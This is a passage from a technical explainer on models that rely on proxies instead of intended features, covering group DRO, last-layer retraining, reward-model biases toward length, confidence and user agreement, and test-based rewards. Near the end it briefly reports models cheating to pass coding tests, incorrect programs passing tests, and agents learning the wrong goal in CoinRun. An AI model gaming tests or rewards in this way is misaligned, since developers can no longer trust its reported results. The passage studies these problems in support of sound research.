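Newer tools, called slice discovery methods, search more systematically for groups of images on which a model fails. *Slicing Through Bias* used one, and the groups it found led the researchers to suspect that drains explained the gap between men and women. *ShortKit-ML* combines slice discovery with probes, fairness measures and causal tests for medical image models. The advantage of slice discovery over probes and concept methods is that the user doesn't have to name a proxy in advance. A person still has to work out what the failing images have in common, then confirm the suspicion with conflict cases or an edit.

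## Training a model to use the intended feature

When a test shows that a model relies on a proxy, the developer can retrain the model in a way that makes the proxy less useful. Some methods require the proxy's value for every training example, others require it for only a small set, and a few don't require it at all. Nearly all need some conflict cases.

### When the data record the proxy

The simplest remedy is to add conflict cases. A developer who can't find more can give the existing ones more weight in the loss. For example, 65 of the 1,000 photographs from city A are conflict cases. Suppose a model that relies on umbrellas has a loss of 0.1 on each photograph it gets right and 2 on each it gets wrong, while a model that relies on signs of rain, which are harder to see, has a loss of 0.3 on every photograph. The average loss is 0.22 for the umbrella model and 0.30 for the rain model,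 so ordinary training favours umbrellas. If the developer gives the four combinations of weather and umbrella equal weight, the averages become 1.05 and 0.30, and training favours signs of rain.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the largest:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *g* for a combination of label and proxy value, and *n* for the number of training examples in that group. Group DRO and equal weighting can select different models when one group is harder than the rest. A model with group losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 has a lower average loss than one with 0.3 in every group, but group DRO selects the second because its highest group loss is lower.

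Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that this objective can fail when large networks memorise the training data. Their Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, and only 56 show waterbirds on land. A network that has memorised those 56 has almost no training loss in any group, so group DRO has almost no loss left to reduce. The researchers therefore kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either with a strong penalty on large weights or by stopping training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images.

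| Training settings | Waterbirds, ordinary loss | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary loss | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The same restrictions made ordinary training worse, because a network that can't fit every example does best on average by getting the rare ones wrong. Under standard settings, group DRO gained 17 points over ordinary training on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues describe it as no better than ordinary training under those settings, which is true of CelebA but not of Waterbirds.

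With the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was still 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Developers can correct for this by adding *C*/√*n* to each group's loss during training, where *n* is the number of training images in the group and *C* is a constant they choose. This term is about eight times as large for a group of 56 images as for the largest group, which has 3,498, so training gives the small group more weight.

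### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO needs the proxy's value for the whole training set. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, propose a cheaper method that needs it only for a small held-back set. The last layer of a network computes a weighted sum of the features that earlier layers extract. They argue that ordinary training often extracts the intended feature but gives the proxy too much weight in that sum. Their method, deep feature reweighting, leaves the earlier layers alone:

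1. Train the network in the ordinary way.
2. From the held-back examples, take the whole of the smallest group and an equal number at random from each other group.
3. Replace the last layer with a logistic regression fitted to this balanced set, using a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with ten random draws and average the weights.

Reusing training examples in step 2 works less well, probably because a network that has memorised them already separates them by features that won't help with new images. Jabbour and colleagues tried a remedy on X-rays that also retrained only the last layer, but it used skewed data and features learned from another diagnosis.

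To check that a network had learned the intended feature, which reweighting requires, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of Waterbirds test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. Even a network whose training images included no conflict cases improved from 38.4% to 94%. But all these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned to recognise birds from it.

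Results were more mixed for networks trained from scratch. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, which was the proxy, and a picture in the bottom half that determined the label. When the halves always matched in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer then predicted the label well if the bottom half showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. For clothing, features from a network trained only on the top halves worked about as well, so the original network may not have learned anything about clothes. When the halves conflicted in 1% of the training images, a new last layer came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three kinds of picture.

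In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, but none of the malignant ones did, so the researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images for retraining and testing.

| Group | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, new last layer |
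|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 77.7%, but this gain probably did not come from ignoring the patch. If the original network had used patches as evidence that a lesion was benign, it should have missed most malignant lesions that had one. Yet pasting a patch made almost no difference (65.0% against 64.4%), so the network may not have detected the pasted patches as patches. Benign images also outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one in training but not in the balanced set. Balancing the classes would by itself make the new layer more likely to classify a lesion as malignant, which fits the gain on malignant images and the loss on benign ones.

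Le and colleagues also found units in the network that responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one. A new last layer can keep or drop such a unit but can't separate its two responses. A network may also discard the intended feature before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore fit the new classifier to features selected from all layers, and report higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

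### When nobody has marked the proxy

A developer may suspect a proxy without having a record of it for the training data. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a first model's mistakes to find the conflict cases. They train this model briefly and collect the training examples it gets wrong, the error set *E*. They then train a second model from the start, multiplying the loss on the error set by a constant λ:

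$$\sum_i w_i\, \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In city A, a first model that relied entirely on umbrellas would misclassify the 65 conflict cases and no others. With λ = 20, those 65 would count as much as 1,300 photographs, more than the other 935 together.

This assumes that the network learns the proxy before the intended feature, as LaBonte and Muthukumar proved for their XOR example. If the intended feature is just as easy to learn, the errors will be a mixture of difficult examples. If the first model trains for too long, it memorises the conflict cases and the error set is empty. Mislabelled examples also end up in the error set. If 2% of the labels in city A were wrong, about 19 of the 83 examples in the set would be mislabelled, and the second model's training would give each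 of them 20 times the normal weight.

Across four datasets, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ordinary training, closing 75% of the gap to group DRO, and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. However, Liu and colleagues chose λ and the length of the first training run using validation data that recorded the proxy, and they found that data essential.

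### How the methods compare on Waterbirds

Kirichenko and colleagues compiled these results for Waterbirds. Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data.

| Method | Where it needs the proxy recorded | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 91.4% | 93.5% |
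| New last layer | Validation data | 92.9% | 94.2% |

Le and colleagues repeated the last-layer experiment and got a close result of 91.3%. The baseline varies more. Worst-group accuracy with ordinary training was 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments and 74.9% here, so gains reported in different papers are hard to compare.

Gourabathina and colleagues ran a newer comparison in which neither the training nor the validation data recorded the proxy. They included their own method, MARLA, which also starts from an ordinary network. MARLA gives more weight to held-back examples for which the network assigns the correct label a low probability. It then finds the few directions in the network's features along which those examples vary most, and corrects the network's scores only along those directions.

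| Method, proxy recorded nowhere | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 57.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% |
| New last layer | 89.0% | 73.7% |
| MARLA | 90.1% | 82.8% |

When its settings were chosen without a record of the proxy, Just Train Twice lost most of its advantage on Waterbirds and did worse than ordinary training on CelebA. Last-layer retraining did much better on Waterbirds without that record, perhaps because half the validation images of each kind of bird have a mismatched background, so a developer who balances those images by label alone still gets many conflict cases. Real validation data are rarely balanced this way, and on CelebA the method fell well short of the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues reached with the proxy recorded.

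MARLA's developers ran this comparison, so MARLA's lead needs independent confirmation. Diverse prototypical ensembles, another recent method, has similar reported results (91.0% and 81.9%). If these figures are correct, recording the proxy now adds only a couple of points on Waterbirds but about six on CelebA.

### Penalties and learning rates

Developers can also change training without looking for the conflict cases. The margin losses described earlier are one example, and a developer can sometimes steer a language-model classifier by naming the intended feature in its prompt. A more traditional method is regularisation, which penalises large weights. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, tested several such penalties on models whose inputs were known causes of an outcome, unidentified causes, and a proxy.

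The penalties worked in a linear model when the proxy was correlated only with the known causes. Most of them leave the known causes unpenalised, so the model can get the same information from those instead. They failed when the proxy was correlated with the unidentified causes or very closely with the outcome. In a small neural network, they failed even when the proxy was correlated only with the known causes.

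A small example shows how a penalty can make reliance worse. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two unidentified causes, *u*₁ + *u*₂, and the proxy *s* equals that sum in the training data. An L1 penalty charges for the sum of the absolute weights. Using the causes costs 2 and using the proxy costs 1, so the model puts all its weight on the proxy. An L2 penalty charges for the sum of the squared weights, and the cheapest exact solution is

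$$\hat y = \tfrac{1}{3}u_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}u_2 + \tfrac{2}{3}s$$

If the proxy also contains a little noise, a model trained without a penalty gives it no weight, while a mild L2 penalty gives it a weight of nearly two-thirds. This contradicts Hong and colleagues' proposition that L2 never increases the weight on a proxy, as do their own experiments, in which L2 sometimes increased the model's reliance on the proxy. Their proof shows that certain combinations of weights shrink, but an individual weight can still grow.

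One penalty that did succeed in the hard cases penalises each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated causal effect. However, the researchers had set the proxy's effect to a thousandth of the others', which a developer could do only by already knowing which feature was the proxy. On real sentence pairs, where negation words were a proxy for contradiction, penalties strong enough to remove the proxy also made the predictions worse.

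Raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, may be more useful. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that higher rates reduced reliance on proxies across many datasets and types of network. They did so at least as much as changes to other common settings, including weight penalties and batch size.

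In their explanation, too, the network learns the proxy first. Large steps make its scores grow quickly, so it becomes confidently wrong about the conflict cases. For example, suppose 10 of the 100 examples in a batch are conflict cases, and the model's scores always have the sign the proxy predicts. The conflict cases contribute 32% of the logistic loss if the scores are all 1 or −1, but 99% if they are all 5 or −5, in which case the next step mostly corrects the conflict cases. With small steps, the network can memorise the conflict cases before they dominate the loss, and keep using the proxy for everything else.

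In the experiments, accuracy on balanced test data correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from conflict cases during training. This supports the explanation but does not prove it. The main charts rescale each measure to its own range, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size. Different learning rates are easy to try, but a rate that is too high makes training collapse.

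### When proxy and label always match

None of these methods can choose between two features that match in every labelled example. The Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) is meant for this situation. In one demonstration, the labelled images showed smiling faces with a red bar underneath and frowning faces with a blue bar. A classifier can separate them by expression or by colour, and colour is much easier. The company that developed ACE reports that the algorithm found both rules.

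Published methods pursue the same aim by training several classifiers at once. Kirichenko and colleagues cite examples by Teney, Lee and Pagliardini and their respective co-authors. In a typical version, the classifiers must all fit the labelled data but disagree on unlabelled images, some of which show frowning faces with red bars. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that two classifiers give to "smiling", one possible penalty on each unlabelled image is

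$$-\log\big[p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)\big]$$

The penalty is 1.71 when both classifiers output 0.9, but 0.20 when one outputs 0.9 and the other 0.1. Training therefore pushes one classifier towards colour and the other towards expression. A person then labels one image of a frowning face with a red bar, and that label determines which classifier to use.

The unlabelled images must include conflict cases, but nobody has to mark them. If most are ordinary cases, this penalty works against the labelled data, because it also rewards disagreement about smiling faces with red bars. A developer with a mixed collection can instead require the two classifiers' answers to be statistically independent. Expression and colour meet this condition when all four combinations are equally common.

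Even then, the classifiers may disagree about the lighting or the shape of the face, and neither may have learned expression, the feature the developer intended. A person who sees only one image would still choose one of the classifiers, so it is safer to check several images. The intended feature may also be too hard to learn while an easier one fits all the labels, as with the cars and trucks.

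The company's only figures for ACE come from CoinRun, a platform game. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, and ordinary agents learned to run right and ignore it. When the coin could be anywhere, these agents did only slightly better than one that ran and jumped to the right at random. An ACE agent that pursued both goals doubled that advantage, and one that received a single answer about the correct goal more than quadrupled it. These results are weaker evidence than those for last-layer retraining, which independent researchers have reproduced.

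### What retraining can cost

A model that stops using a proxy usually does worse on ordinary cases. Le and colleagues' results for Waterbirds allow an estimate of when this is worth it. If the two kinds of bird are as common as in the training data, last-layer retraining raised accuracy on conflict cases by 8.3 points and lowered it on the others by 3.4. The retrained model therefore makes fewer mistakes overall only if conflict cases are more than about 29% of the images in use:

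$$\frac{3.4}{3.4 + 8.3} \approx 0.29$$

Conflict cases make up 5% of the training data. Retraining can still be right when they make up less than 29% of cases if mistakes on them do more harm than other mistakes, as when a pneumothorax goes untreated.

The loss of accuracy is larger when the proxy is informative. Texture, for example, can mislead a network but is often good evidence of what an object is. Kirichenko and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When the network chose one of those two objects, it chose the one matching the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images without their natural textures raised this to 34.0%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%.

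A model may also replace the proxy the developer removed with another one. Suppose drivers in city A turn on their headlights when it rains, and the developer balances the data by umbrella. A model that detects headlights will do well in all four weather-and-umbrella groups, so group DRO will not penalize it. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues reported that reducing image models' reliance on one proxy often increased their reliance on another.

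Gourabathina and colleagues prove a related result about group DRO. For at least one choice of omitted group, either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups, or group DRO could reach a solution that is worse than ordinary training for the omitted group. The result does not imply that every omitted group suffers. When the researchers marked only one demographic group at a time in CivilComments, group DRO's accuracy on the worst-performing of all the groups ranged from 62.9% to 66.7%. Ordinary training scored 48.0% in that comparison but 63.2% in another table in the same article, so it is unclear whether group DRO helped.

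### Choosing a method with 50 conflict cases

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled photographs, including 25 of dry streets with umbrellas and 25 of rainy streets without them. Just Train Twice would add nothing, because the developer already knows which cases conflict. Group DRO worked on Waterbirds with a group of only 56 examples, but it needed more conflict cases to choose the settings and test the result. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, also warns that Group DRO can overfit small groups. Last-layer retraining is the better first choice because it has few settings to tune and takes little computation.

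The developer could start with a network already trained on a large photograph collection and train it further on 750 of the matching photographs. This leaves 200 matching photographs and all 50 conflict cases for training the last layer. Leaving the conflict cases out of the first stage makes the proxy match the label perfectly there, which would be risky for a network trained from scratch, but it also prevents the network from memorising those cases.

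The developer divides the 50 conflict cases into five sets of ten, with five of each kind, so that they can be used for both retraining and testing. In each round, the developer sets aside one set for testing and fits the new last layer on the other 40 conflict cases plus 20 matching photographs of rain and 20 of dry weather, a balanced set of 80. The developer must choose the strength of the penalty without looking at the ten test cases. After five rounds, every conflict case has a prediction from a layer that was fitted without it.

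Suppose the original network gets 10 of the 50 conflict cases right and the retrained versions get 38. The 95% confidence intervals are 11–33% and 63–86%, so the improvement is clear. If another method gets 41, the difference of three cases is too small to justify switching. Worst-group accuracy is even less certain, because each kind of conflict case has only 25 examples, which makes the margin of error as large as 18 percentage points.

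If retraining barely helps, the network may not have extracted the signs of rain, or 40 conflict cases may be too few to find them. Features from earlier layers are easy to try next. If retraining does help, and accuracy on the matching photographs is still acceptable, the developer can fit the final version to all 50 conflict cases. New photographs of both kinds of conflict case would then be the most useful to label, first to test that version and later to retrain it.

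## Proxies in reward models, graders and trained agents

An umbrella detector doesn't cause anyone to open an umbrella, so its mistakes don't affect the photographs it receives next. This changes when a developer uses the detector's answers as a reward for training another model, called the policy. Training makes the policy produce highly scored outputs more often, including those where the proxy is present without the property.

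Suppose an image generator starts out producing pictures in the same proportions as the photographs from city A, and a developer rewards it for every picture the detector classifies as rain. After enough training, every picture contains an umbrella and earns the full reward. If the mix of weather among umbrella pictures stays the same, the share of pictures showing rain rises from 30% to 88.5%, although conflict cases also rise, from 6.5% to 11.5%. If the generator starts from city B's proportions, every picture again earns the full reward, but rain rises only from 10% to 20%, while conflict cases rise from 37% to 80%.

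With a graded score, training can keep favouring more extreme pictures, perhaps streets packed with umbrellas, that nobody has tested the detector on.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question. Developers of language models therefore ask people which of two responses they prefer, and train a reward model to score responses in a way that fits these choices. The scores then train the policy, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, use the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response *y*⁺ to *y*⁻ for prompt *x* is

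$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score. If two responses score 2 and 1, the probability that a person prefers the first is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more probable.

Developers then train the policy to get high scores, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the same language model before this training. The strength of the penalty is β, and the policy that strikes the best balance is

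$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response's original probability is thus multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A smaller β means stronger optimisation.

In open preference datasets, people chose the longer response 56–63% of the time, according to figures from Singhal and colleagues that Wang and colleagues cite. Reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score, and optimising a policy against that score can enlarge the imbalance much further. Suppose a reward model has learned only that long answers beat short ones 60% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the original odds of a long answer by about 58. A policy that started with equal shares of long and short answers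 would then write long ones 98% of the time.

Both faults in the rain example can contribute to this. A person's choice is a proxy label for quality, since people may pick an answer because it looks thorough. Even if every choice reflected quality alone, length could still become a proxy feature, because thorough answers tend to be longer.

### What reward models favoured in 2026

RM-Bench, a test for reward models, includes pairs of answers in which style conflicts with correctness. It presents correct and incorrect answers as short text, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings and lists. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, an open language model. It preferred the correct answer in 87.6% of pairs where that answer had the more elaborate style and 70.6% where the styles matched. Where the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, the model preferred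 the correct one in 42.4% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, tested five other reward models, which averaged 52.5% accuracy on these hard pairs. On a second set of style conflicts, taken from a large dataset of human votes, the average was only 32.8%, with individual models ranging from 20.3% to 50.7%.

More recent reward models don't always favour length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words, and padded versions of them averaged 477. An older model did no better than chance on the normal versions but picked the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Developers of several newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for length, but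 they overcorrected, and these models picked the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was padded.

Confidence is a more consistent proxy. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to a wrong answer that was hedged, so a policy that learns from them gets more reward for a wrong answer when it sounds sure.

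Agreement with the user was another proxy. The researchers used only questions that a reward model had answered correctly without help, then added a user's wrong suggestion. The models favoured the wrong suggestion in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases.

Fein and colleagues partly removed some of these preferences. For hedging, they found the direction in the reward model's activations that separated hedged from direct answers, and subtracted each response's component along it. This method worked for length and hedging, but for agreement it could not reduce support for wrong suggestions without also reducing support for right ones or having some other unwanted effect.

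Liu and colleagues showed how such preferences affect a policy by training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with one of the reward models that favoured style. Its answers grew from 274 to 331 words on average, but their quality, which another language model rated from 1 to 10, rose only from 4.24 to 4.29. After they edited the reward model to rely less on several features, the same training produced answers that averaged 285 words and scored 4.53 for quality. A second policy's answers became shorter with the edited reward model and were rated about the same as with the original. The quality rating is another proxy, and the evaluation did not cover overconfidence.

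### A length penalty that made answers overconfident

The obvious way to stop a policy from writing too much is to subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters, using a reward model from the newer group above. They changed the reward to

$$\tilde R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

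The researchers trained policies with penalty strengths λ of 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds per strength and 600 steps per policy. Their training method, GRPO, compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. At λ = 8, an answer that is 34 tokens (words or pieces of words) shorter gains 2.7 points.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
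| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence stated by the policy | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the harm.

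Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because the pressure to score well moves from one proxy to another. Their explanation is that shortening an answer tends to remove hedges, and reward models score the result as more confident. That fits Fein and colleagues' measurements. But the 15-point loss of accuracy is much larger than the 4-point rise in confidence, and some of the loss may have a simpler cause, such as having less room to work out the answer. The experiment also used only one small policy and one reward model.

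The penalty did not significantly change how often the policy gave in to users, although sycophancy and length are also linked. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A correlation between two features therefore doesn't guarantee that penalising one will noticeably change the other.

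### Why a fixed test set can't reveal the substitution

An invented example shows how the pressure moves. Describe each response by its length and its confidence, both scaled to have a variance of 1. In the reference policy's responses, the two have a correlation of −0.5, because long answers contain more hedges. The reward model gives each feature a weight of 1. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the formula for the best policy leaves their spread unchanged and shifts their averages by the covariance matrix times the weights, divided by β:

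$$\frac{1}{\beta}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{\beta}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now the developer sets the weight on length to zero and changes nothing else:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{\beta}\begin{pmatrix} -0.5 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

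Answers become shorter than the reference policy's, as intended, but the drift in confidence doubles from 0.5/β to 1/β. Before it was removed, the reward for length had reduced this drift by favouring long, hedged answers. The reward model's weight on confidence has not changed, so inspecting its weights would reveal nothing wrong.

The outcome depends on correlations in the policy's own responses. Suppose a third feature, correctness, also has a weight of 1, is uncorrelated with confidence, and is the only feature that matters to the developer. The table shows how removing the weight on length affects four reference policies.

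| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3/β | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5/β | +0.3/β | Success, but with more confidence |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5/β | −0.3/β | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3/β | Overcorrection |

If the developer tests the edited reward model on a fixed set of responses collected earlier from other models, every test score is the same in all four rows, because the reward model, the edit and the test responses are the same. Lamparth and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove their result. Their result covers ranking accuracy and any other score that a developer can compute from a fixed test set, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in it.

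The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Test scores can mislead in practice, however. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Ivison and colleagues (2024) in which the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench, a widely used test, produced the weakest policy.

Even with the same reference policy, a test that only checks which response scores higher can miss a change in scale. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving β. In the Gaussian example, it would double every shift.

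### Measuring the trained policy's own output

The remedy is to train or select with both the original and the edited reward model, then compare the resulting outputs. Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring true quality and every other spurious feature on these outputs is enough to distinguish the outcomes. The proof is short because they define the outcomes by these same measurements. Measuring true quality is harder in practice and usually requires another proxy, such as accuracy on questions with known answers.

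They recommend reporting at least length, confidence and sycophancy, along with any change in the scale of the scores. Developers should do this with two or more reference policies from different families. One version that needs less compute is best-of-N selection, in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt and the reward model picks one. This avoids training a new policy but optimises more weakly. Finding no problem also tells developers only about the features they measured.

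Published work seldom meets this standard. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on removing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to establish success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-evaluation. Another twelve reported better quality in the policy's output but did not fully measure the other features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the quality of the policy's output, and none of the 30 measured its confidence.

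One re-evaluation found that a correction for length bias can reduce the bias across prompts but make it worse within them. Huang and colleagues' calibration method estimates the relationship between length and score across all prompts and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, it cut the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But in training, a policy's responses are compared only with other responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models gave higher scores to shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. In one test on mathematics problems, the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 points.

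Fein and colleagues' method did better on this measure. It reduced the average within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved a length-adjusted measure of quality for four of the five reward models. The two research teams overlap, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### Changing the comparisons

A developer can also correct the data before the reward model learns from them. Wang and colleagues estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would affect losses on RM-Bench's easy, matched and hard pairs. They then retrained the reward model with weights chosen to make it worse on the easy pairs and better on the hard ones.

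Accuracy on the hard pairs rose by 14.2 points to 56.6%, while accuracy on the easy pairs fell by 14.0 points to 73.6%. On matched pairs, where style does not help, accuracy fell slightly from 70.6% to 69.1%. The reward model relied less on style but did not get better at judging content. Because the weights were set using RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 is a more independent test, and accuracy there fell by 1.4 points. The same weights worked on smaller and larger models from the same family, which suggests that they reflect properties of the comparisons themselves.

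Another way to change the data is to use ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in a proxy feature, such as a long and a short version of the same answer. The developer picks the winner of each pair at random, so the feature doesn't predict the label within these pairs. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) study ties for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

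Theory by Moya and co-authors identifies two reasons why a policy relies on a proxy feature. The feature may be more common in winning responses, or it may be correlated with a feature that matters and get credit for that feature's effect. Both are properties of the distribution of comparisons, so collecting more comparisons from the same source doesn't help, but adding ties, where neither response wins, does help, at least in the simplified models that the theory covers.

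Let *m* be the policy's margin on a tie, meaning the difference between the rewards it implicitly gives the two responses. Averaged over both possible labels, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\right], \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The loss on a tie is lowest when the margin *m* is 0, so training pushes the policy towards indifference between the two responses and has no effect if the policy is already indifferent. The push is proportional to tanh(*m*/2), so it is 7.6 times as strong for a margin of 2 as for a margin of 0.2, if the responses differ by the same amount.

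Some ties therefore waste computation, and a few can even increase reliance on the proxy, because the policy adjusts its other weights in response. Moya and colleagues compare two ways of choosing ties. One estimates each tie's effect on the policy's reliance, which takes a lot of computation. The other picks the ties with the largest margins. They prove that this second method is the best on average among those that use only the margins, if the differences between tied responses follow a particular Gaussian distribution. In simple models, neural networks and language models, both methods reduced reliance about as much as random selection did, but with fewer ties.

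The method needs a reliable way to change the proxy without changing the quality. This is easy for formatting but harder for length, because cutting an answer in half usually removes some of its content. Developers also have to know which features to vary. If they vary only length, the policy could still drift towards confident-sounding answers, so they need to run the same checks on its output as they would after a length penalty.

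### Automatic tests as labels for correct work

For programming tasks, developers can replace the reward model with automatic tests and reward programs that pass. This avoids a preference for style, but "passes the tests" is still a proxy label for "is correct", because an incorrect program can pass and a correct one can fail.

Tests can reject good work, as some do in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from the set (27.6%) that models often failed to solve. At least 82 of the audited problems (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model's failure on the audited problems is therefore weak evidence that it can't do the work. The proportion of faulty tests is probably lower among the other problems, since OpenAI chose to audit ones where models kept failing.

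Work can also pass tests without doing what the task asked for. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

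In training, incorrect solutions that pass the tests matter most on hard problems. Suppose 20% of a policy's attempts at an easy problem are correct and another 1% are incorrect but pass the tests. Strong training leaves only attempts that pass, and if their proportions stay the same, about 5% of them are wrong. On a hard problem, where 0.1% of attempts are correct and another 1% are incorrect but pass, 91% of the remaining attempts are wrong. If the tests also reject half the correct solutions to the hard problem, the share rises to 95%.

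A test suite that worked well for one model may therefore fail for a stronger or more heavily trained one. As with a reward model, the developer has to check a sample of the trained policy's outputs that pass the tests.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

A policy can also go wrong when every reward it receives is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from the platform game CoinRun, in which agents trained with the coin at the right-hand end learned to run right. The designers wanted agents to collect the coin and rewarded them for doing so, but running to the end earned the same reward in every training level.

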